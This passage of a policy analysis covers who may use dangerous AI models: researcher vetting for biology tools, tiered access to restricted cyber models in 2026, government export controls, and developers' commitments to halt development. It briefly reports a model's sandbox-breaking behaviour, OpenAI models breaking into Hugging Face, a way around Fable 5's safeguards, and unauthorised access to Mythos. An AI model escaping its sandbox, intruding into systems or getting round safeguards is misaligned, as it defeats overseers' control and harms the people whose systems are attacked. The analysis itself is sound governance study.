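Suppose two people want to study why some patients' immune systems reject gene therapies. One runs a laboratory at an American university. The other has no institutional affiliation, lives in a poorer country and works with a patients' group. The table shows what would probably happen to each under Carter and Butchello's scheme.

| Access requested | University laboratory | Unaffiliated researcher |
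|---|---|---|
| Level 1 in any form, or level 2 through an API | No check | No check |
| Full level 2 model, or level 3 through an API | A university email address is probably enough | Possible through the patients' group, if a person reads the explanation |
| Full level 3 model, or level 4 through an API | Identity document, publications and a short reason | Identity document and a reason, but no publications, so the result depends on the reviewer |
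| Full level 4 model | Grant papers, institutional oversight and a colleague's confirmation | Probably refused, with none of these to show |

An unaffiliated researcher may have the same purpose as an affiliated one and be equally trustworthy, but is at a disadvantage because the usual evidence of legitimacy is evidence of belonging to an institution. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that such vetting measures favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

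Vetting can wrongly refuse many honest applicants for each attacker it stops. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 honest people and two attackers apply for access. Reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of the 800 honest applicants from well-known institutions (16 people) and 30% of the other 200 (60 people), so one-fifth of the honest applicants receive almost four-fifths of the wrongful refusals. If the checks catch one of the two attackers, reviewers have refused 76 honest people to stop one attacker. That may be worth it for a model that could cause a pandemic, but hardly for a level 2 tool.

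An API helps the unaffiliated researcher. Because the gene-therapy tool is at level 3, a researcher who accepts API access only needs to show a connection with a relevant group. The host also supplies the computing power and usually an easier way to use the model.

Objective criteria would help with the remaining checks if they list more than one way to meet each requirement. A reviewer could accept a reference from a health ministry or a hospital in place of publications, and a description of supervised work in place of a grant. One interviewee wanted a person rather than an automatic filter to assess the evidence. A filter would reject an unfamiliar email address without any further check. Telling applicants why they were refused would let honest ones supply what was missing, but dishonest ones could use the same information.

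The law in a host's country can prevent it from approving some applicants. In March 2024 a doctoral student at the Center of Molecular Immunology in Cuba, posting as CeciliaGG (2024) in *Institute for academic email recognition*, asked why a protein-modelling server called ROSIE did not recognise the centre's email address. The student was told that sanctions made it difficult to let people in Cuba use computers in the United States, so the service could not approve Cuban addresses. An open download would have been better for this student than API access, because the host had to obey its own country's law. A platform with hosts in several countries might avoid some of these refusals.

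OpenAI offers eligible laboratories at universities in the United States sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, but without the API, according to *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* (October 2026). A university elsewhere would need a business agreement with OpenAI. Unaffiliated researchers have no obvious way to get access, since the ordinary routes go through an organisation. The biodefence programme accepts teams from any country, but a study of gene therapy would probably not count as biodefence.

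### Insiders and stolen accounts

Vetting works least well on people who pass it honestly and later decide to misuse the model. When a company approves an organisation, it also relies on that organisation's judgement about its staff. For example, the IT department of Washington University in St. Louis gives the university's researchers access to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind through a dedicated workspace. OpenAI can check the university's rules, but the university is much better placed to notice if a scientist is behaving strangely.

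The number of users matters even if nearly all of them are honest. If 100 approved organisations each admit 50 people, and one person in 10,000 would misuse the model, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of the 5,000 users would misuse it. Limiting each person to the abilities their work requires would reduce what a dishonest user could do, as would requiring a second person to approve the riskiest requests, although this second measure would also slow down honest users.

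An attacker can also take over an honest user's account. Identity checks at admission cannot detect this, because the account belongs to a real and approved scientist. The host would have to notice a login from a new place or questions unrelated to the scientist's project. Physical security keys, which a user must have at hand to log in, make accounts harder to steal. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its cyber programme, says that checks on identity and purpose are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and the company also relies on other safeguards.

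### Copied weights

The framework's weakest point is that it lets some users have the full model even at level 4. A specific project justifies access for a limited time, but the user still has a copy of the weights after the project ends. The licence forbids sharing, and the developer could sue over a breach, but by then the model might have spread across the internet, as Meta's Llama did.

A protected system can give vetted users access to a model while preventing them from downloading its weights. Carter and Butchello leave this as one option among several, but for level 4 models it should probably be the rule, with exceptions only for institutions that can protect the weights as well as the developer can. Scientists could still run tests that an ordinary API does not allow, though they would lose some convenience and depend on the developer to keep the system running.

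### What managed access costs academic developers

A university group that posts a model's weights online has almost nothing more to do. A group that manages access has to pay for hosting, get a lawyer to draft a licence, and find someone to check applicants for as long as the tool exists. Even level 2's simple registration could be hard to keep up where staff turn over quickly. The checks at levels 3 and 4 take more time and need people who can judge a research project. The group may also have to negotiate with its journal, since most scientific journals and many funders require open data and tools.

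Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow the scheme, and to pay for standard licences so that each group doesn't have to write its own. They also want shared platforms to take over most of the work. A platform for people who already share a funder or research programme would suit level 3 and 4 tools, because its members know one another and their projects. An independent platform open to a wider public would suit the many lower-level tools, and could attract users by letting them compare similar models.

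Such platforms would be expensive to run, and the choice of host affects who will use them. American national laboratories have the computers and experience to host even very large models, but some scientists abroad could find it hard to join a platform run by the United States government. They might more easily trust an international host, though it would first have to settle which country's export rules and sanctions apply.

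## Restricted cyber models in 2026 and who chose their users

The biggest experiment with vetted users so far has been in cybersecurity. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI built models that are very good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker could use) and writing exploits (code that uses those flaws). To give defenders a head start, both companies offered the least restricted versions only to users they had approved. For part of June, the United States government made much of the decision about who could use them.

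### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

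Anthropic had no formal programme for choosing members. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying it for access. On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly got access.

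Anthropic was in a hurry because it did not expect its lead to last. It forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

### One model released as Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to the partners who already had Mythos Preview. A week earlier, CyberScoop had reported that Anthropic would not release models of this class to the public because it lacked sufficient safeguards. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to release such models safely, so its plans changed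 mainly in how soon it would do so.

Anthropic released the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Fable's safeguards block exploit writing, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and most biology research. An older Claude model answers blocked requests instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

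Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos through a programme with published criteria. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software.
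- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and each may have up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access covers the riskiest authorised testing, for example of power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Each organisation may have up to 25 users. Members of Project Glasswing are moving to this tier.

Some uses, such as extortion, election interference and attacks that overload a service, remain off limits to everyone. Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester gets no extra help with biology. Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

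Business customers outside the programme can still benefit from Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities and tracks the repairs. The product shares a dangerous model's findings without giving every customer unrestricted use of the model.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI initially took a broader approach, planning in April to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Those who passed the strictest checks would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but the company began with a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers.

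The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on systems and advanced vulnerability research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced both tiers on 10 August, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra security training. The model is available only through Daybreak Red.

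At launch, users in the Blue tier got GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate system that screens security requests, but the model's own training still made it refuse some of them. Users in the Red tier got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra have stricter terms. OpenAI offers them with standard safeguards to ordinary users and to customers approved for Blue, and only Red customers get reduced refusals. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

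A still smaller group can use GPT-6 Cyber, which came out on 5 November. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cyber risk and says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Red customers need separate approval to use it and must connect from an approved internet address. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI planned to offer it to all Red customers within weeks.

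Google also withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in 2026. It said on 30 September that it would make only a limited release for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Who can be admitted | What they get | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October | Makers of critical software, later also infrastructure operators | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Anthropic; from June, also subject to US government approval |
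| Anthropic's Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards relaxed for defensive work | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Penetration testing firms and in-house attack teams | The same models, with exploit development allowed | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Teams authorised to test critical systems | The same models, for the highest-risk testing | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
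| Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several other models, but not on Astra | OpenAI |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber and fewer refusals on Astra | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers with separate approval | OpenAI's strongest cyber model | OpenAI |

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly swapped positions since April, when Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations to Mythos Preview and OpenAI talked of thousands of users. An independent researcher can now apply for Anthropic's newest Mythos model, but not for reduced refusals on Astra. However, Defense Access still excludes offensive work, so the researcher would not get everything Mythos can do.

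OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved businesses offer these abilities to their customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that may build OpenAI's models into security products and services. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product or service, and does not yet approve products that let users prompt the model directly.

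### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

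Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's reported findings. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced the OpenBSD flaw to a fix issued on 25 March and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. He concluded that restricting the model was reasonable. His check shows that one finding was real, but it provides little evidence about the thousands whose details Anthropic had not yet disclosed.

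The larger advance was from finding flaws to exploiting them. In an Anthropic test that Willison quotes, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. This is the best evidence for treating Mythos differently from earlier models, though it again comes from the developer.

Software makers have confirmed other results. Google fixed a serious flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found in Chrome. Mozilla classified 81 Firefox flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber as high-severity, according to UA.News. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many vulnerabilities as Mythos 5.1 in their respective scans. Mozilla is not a neutral judge, because it has worked closely with Anthropic all year, but it has little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser.

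The restricted models are now less clearly stronger than the public ones. On Anthropic's test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a footnote, calls the two roughly equal on its other cyber tests. The public can already use Opus 5.5 with safeguards on, so the benefit to vetted users is increasingly the removal of safeguards rather than a stronger model.

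Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. This work burdens volunteers most. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, as saying he spends hours a day on security reports, many of them very good. Giving more people access to a restricted model to find flaws could add to his backlog unless they also help write the repairs.

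Reports on GPT-6 Cyber show how easily flaws found can be confused with flaws fixed. OpenAI said the model helped create working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing another outlet, says all the flaws had been reported and patched. UA.News says that OpenAI gave Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, and that Mozilla had only begun releasing fixes. The UA.News account seems safer to rely on.

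Defenders can also patch some vulnerabilities without a restricted model. CyberScoop reported in June that customers had patched more than 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Security, which then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8.

### Refusal rates and who measured them

OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue raised that only to 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

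This test consists of the kind of request that OpenAI reserves for Red, so Blue's very poor result does not show how much it helps someone investigate a break-in or check a patch. A high completion rate also reflects willingness more than skill. On a separate test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports.

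These figures come from OpenAI's own test, and TechRadar said in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* that it could not verify them independently. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for Astra in its description of the programme.

Anthropic reports a different measure, the number of blocks in early use. Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks it eliminated were on harmless requests, which would help defenders who never apply for vetting.

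The number of blocks alone cannot establish that. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, of which 20 came from real attackers. Fable 5.2 would block about 450, and those could include all 20 or none. Outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests get through and how many harmless ones the model blocks. METR, Frontier Design and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the underlying model before its release, but the figures on blocks are Anthropic's own.

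Nobody outside the companies appears to have checked whether they admit the right people. As with GPT-Rosalind, neither company states in its programme description how many applicants it has refused or users it has removed for misuse.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's restrictions failed early on. A little over a month after the launch of Glasswing, thevergetoday.pages.dev reported that at least a few unauthorised parties had got access to Mythos. It did not say who they were or what they did with the model, so the report supports only the conclusion that a short list of reputable members did not keep everyone else out.

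### The government steps in, June 2026

On 2 June, hours after Anthropic announced it was expanding Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order described the framework as voluntary, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licences or permits for new models.

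Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, to bar foreign nationals in the United States and abroad from using either model. Anthropic then shut both down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

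According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The worry was reasonable, since Fable and Mythos, like Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, are the same model with different safeguards. But Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, told reporters he found no risks beyond those of other public models.

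Two weeks later the government began to approve users. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, O'Brien reported. OpenAI did not name them. It said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It also said some risks might be unforeseen. Hours later Anthropic announced that it could restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

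For a few days, the government allowed a small group of known American organisations to use the less restricted version of the model while Fable 5, the safer version, remained unavailable. This makes some sense because such a group is much easier to check than the general public, and the government doubted the safeguards that were supposed to make checking users unnecessary.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the conditions set out in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or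 Anthropic broke its commitments.

### What became of the vetting

The US government finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models on 3 August. The framework is meant to test the models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Wang (2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*) reported that the government did not disclose the document, the tests, or when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

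Some of the vetting has moved into the companies' own programmes. In August SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was widening Glasswing "alongside US government partners". The government now helps review every application for Specialized Access, but nobody has published rules for its part in those decisions. A refused applicant may not be able to tell whether the company or an official objected.

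In October President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by early February 2027.

Some members of Congress want to make review compulsory. A bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine covered models before release, for 30 days or, if extended, 60. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release a model if the agency missed its deadline. The bill would give the state great influence over whether and how a model is released, and therefore over who gets it, but would not require the state to choose each user.

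### The company as judge

The developer knows its model best, sees how people use it, and can change a user's access the same day. It also has a strong reason to avoid an attack that would be traced to its product. Speed matters a great deal to defenders, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Few public agencies could match that for thousands of applicants.

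The main objection is that the developer can favour some companies over their competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that after news of Mythos leaked, shares in seven security companies fell by between 5% and 11% because investors feared that AI would reduce demand for their products. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, then became Glasswing launch partners. Some of the other five may have been among the 40 or so additional members. But a company that can decide which competitors in another industry get an important tool has power over that industry, even if it uses it fairly.

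Axios observed in June that restricted access let the two companies earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers, at a time when both were considering selling shares to the public. This gives the companies a reason to admit large customers quickly and to describe their models as too dangerous for others to release.

Both companies have reduced these problems since June. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant, and OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees access. Favouritism is less of a danger now that organisations can apply instead of having to lobby for an invitation. The price of Mythos has fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens, the chunks of text companies use to measure usage. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source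 maintainers. Still, Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and a rejected applicant's only recourse is to apply again after seven days.

### The state as judge

A government has information that companies lack, including intelligence about which apparently respectable organisations work for a hostile state. It can look at every developer's model, so an attacker refused by one company cannot just try another. It is also responsible for the hospitals and power grids that a mistake would harm, and unlike a company it answers to voters. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

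These are good arguments for giving the state a role, but the way it used its power in June was much harder to defend. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" without a law, a process or oversight. Outsiders could not compare the approved customers with those left out, because neither the criteria nor OpenAI's list was public.

Secrecy makes political favour hard to rule out. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war. Trump had also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. This doesn't show that politics caused the June order, and the government restricted OpenAI too. But OpenAI negotiated a limited launch in advance, while Anthropic lost a product already on sale. A published standard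 would have let outsiders judge whether this difference came from the models or from the companies' relationships with the administration.

When one state selects the users, it also excludes foreigners. Ten days after Anthropic opened Glasswing to organisations in more than fifteen countries, the directive cut them off, and the first users to return were American. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to have its own AI. The exclusion can also hurt Americans, because they use software maintained in other countries. If a foreign maintainer cannot use the best tool to look for flaws, everyone who runs the software stays exposed to those flaws.

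The case for nationality rules is stronger for the most dangerous capabilities. A government may reasonably refuse to let another state's agencies use a model built in its country to practise attacks on power grids, but that does not by itself justify stopping a foreign hospital from using the model to check its own network.

### An independent body as judge

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Such a body would not sell models or face elections. It could vet each applicant once on behalf of all developers, publish its criteria and hear appeals. It could also include members from several countries, which might make foreign defenders more willing to trust it.

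Outside organizations already do some of the checking of firms that apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, though Anthropic makes the final decision. A penetration testing firm can rely on accreditation from CREST, which certifies security testers, or full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Smaller or newer firms often lack an accreditation, but Anthropic accepts other evidence from them, including certified staff and a recent test report.

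A full independent body would need people who understand the models, but most of those people work for the companies that might also end up paying for it. It would lack classified information unless governments shared it. It also could not overrule export controls, so even if it had existed in June and approved every foreign member of Glasswing, Anthropic would still have had to cut them off.

### The cost of slow decisions

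Slow approval is dangerous whoever chooses the users. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the people responding to the attack could not use frontier models, according to a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Even a two-day review is too slow for a victim already under attack. Defenders would do better to get approval in advance, and a programme could offer temporary emergency access to those who have not.

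More demanding reviews take longer. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. It sets no target for applications it reviews with the government. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

Review before release can shorten the defenders' lead. If rivals will match a model in six months, a 60-day review takes about a third of that time. The June order causes a shorter delay, since trusted partners get the model after the government's 30 days. Reviewers could avoid much of the loss by letting a few maintainers of critical software start repairs while testing continues.

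It seems best to divide the work. An independent body could write the criteria and hear appeals, and the companies could apply the criteria day to day, since they can act fastest and can watch for misuse. The state could block particular users, or a whole model, on published grounds and for a limited time, with a confidential hearing when the evidence is secret. The few teams that want to test attacks on power grids or banks should need the state's approval from the start. The companies would still have considerable power because they would interpret the criteria, so an outside auditor should regularly examine a sample of the applications they accepted and refused.

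## Commitments, laws and actual decisions to stop

Vetting users limits harm only after someone has decided to build a model. Several leading developers have also published rules about when they would withhold a model or stop developing it. Most of these rules are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work on some of their strongest models, so their conduct can be compared with their promises.

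### Promises to halt development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds: biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and the ability to speed up AI research. For each, it sets a High threshold, at which a model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, at which a model creates a new kind of danger.

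In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human help once connected to the right equipment. In hacking, a model is High if, for example, it can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. It is Critical if it can on its own find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems.

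OpenAI promises to secure a model that reaches its High threshold during development and to have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing it. At the Critical threshold, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

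The promise therefore covers training and internal use as well as release. But it mostly concerns models that OpenAI has already begun to develop, whereas Hanke and colleagues want reviewers to decide before training. The halt also ends once OpenAI has the safeguards. OpenAI makes no provision for permanently abandoning a model that is too dangerous and not useful enough.

An internal Safety Advisory Group considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. Benefits are not formally part of the decision, so on paper the process is closer to a limit on risk than to a weighing of risks against benefits.

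In practice, the ceiling depends on one person. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision, which works as a check if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive. Business Today reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic fear executives could put commercial interests ahead of safety.

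Other companies have made similar promises. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 committed the company to stop developing a model that reached "critical" risk if it could not reduce that risk, and not to release a model at "high" risk, the next level down. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence on its own. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in May 2024 and since revised, said the company would pause further development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached the company's warning thresholds before protections were ready.

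### How competitors affect the promises

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's condition has some logic, since a pause prevents less harm when a rival is close behind. But when several companies are level, none has a significant lead, so if all of them adopted the condition, none would have to pause.

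OpenAI keeps its promise to halt but allows itself to lower its safeguards in response to a rival. It must first confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has posted its weights online with almost no protection. The main restraint is therefore OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

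OpenAI's framework measures the help a model gives to novices in biology against the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a model cannot drop below OpenAI's threshold just because other companies have released similar ones. Hanke and colleagues' baseline, by contrast, rises with each new release.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

The policy DeepSeek published in December 2026 matters because the company built its popularity on open weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area, so a high overall benchmark score does not by itself lead to restrictions.

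A model weaker than the best open-weight model in an area is at the lowest level, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary checks. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model but trails the leading closed systems is at the middle level. Inc. Russia reports that a middle-level model requires a further assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee, and that DeepSeek may release it in stages.

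The top level covers models that match or beat the leading closed systems in at least one area. DeepSeek will publish these models' weights only if it has documented that the models remain sufficiently far below its red lines. If it can't document this, it may delay the release, substitute another version or restrict particular abilities.

DeepSeek also promises to test any model it might publish with the protections of its own online service removed, which is the right test for open weights. It is less clear how DeepSeek will decide what is too dangerous. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the company says it bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and a young international debate. Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* reports that cybersecurity experts will rate the risk and decide whether DeepSeek can publish the weights.

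The levels depend on what other companies have released, so a model's level can fall while its abilities stay the same. For example, a DeepSeek model that equaled the best closed model at hacking would start at the top level. If an American company then released a much stronger closed model, the DeepSeek model would drop to the middle level, and if somebody released a stronger open-weight model, it would drop to the lowest.

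The drop to the lowest level makes sense, because attackers can already download something better. The drop from the top to the middle is harder to defend, because a closed model with monitoring and safeguards does not give attackers the help that a weaker but unprotected download would.

Still, the policy is a considerable change from ordinary practice in China. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese AI companies. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

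| Rule | What it covers | What the company promises | What can relax it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Security during development; release | Adequate safeguards before release | A rival's release without comparable safeguards | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse |
| OpenAI, Critical | Development, internal use and release | A halt until it has specified adequate safeguards | The same | The same |
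| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Development | No pause if it lacks a significant lead | A competitor close behind or ahead | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek, middle level | Release of weights | Further assessment, mitigation and approval | A stronger open-weight model elsewhere | Internal ethics committee |
| DeepSeek, top level | Release of weights | No release without a documented safety margin | A stronger closed model elsewhere | DeepSeek and its experts |

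DeepSeek's conditions, like OpenAI's, are about danger and don't cover the benefits of a particular model. DeepSeek does defend open weights in general for their value to research, competition and independent safety testing.

### What the law adds

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to a legal stopping rule for general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to set criteria in advance for how much large-scale risk they will accept, with a margin for error. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks meet those criteria. If the risks are too high, or soon will be, the company must deal with them before continuing, for example by adding safeguards, restricting who gets the model or withdrawing it from the market.

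Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it is meeting its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code covers development as well as sale. Its weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges its own models against them, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply.

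California also relies on companies' own rules. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop. A company takes less legal risk by promising little, since it can be fined for breaking a strict promise but not for declining to make one.

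OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both the California law and the EU code. It overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework* in some areas, but OpenAI maintains the two separately. Breaking the promise to halt at the Critical threshold would therefore not necessarily break the law.

In its draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, advises developers to estimate a model's dangerous abilities before building it and to decide how much misuse risk they would accept. It recommends going ahead only when they can manage the remaining risk, including the risk of theft. This broadly resembles the review that Hanke and colleagues propose, but the guidance has no legal force, and a developer that ignores it faces no penalty. The federal policy on risky biology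 research does restrict funding, but it exempts most work on building models.

### Bans on tools that generate abuse images

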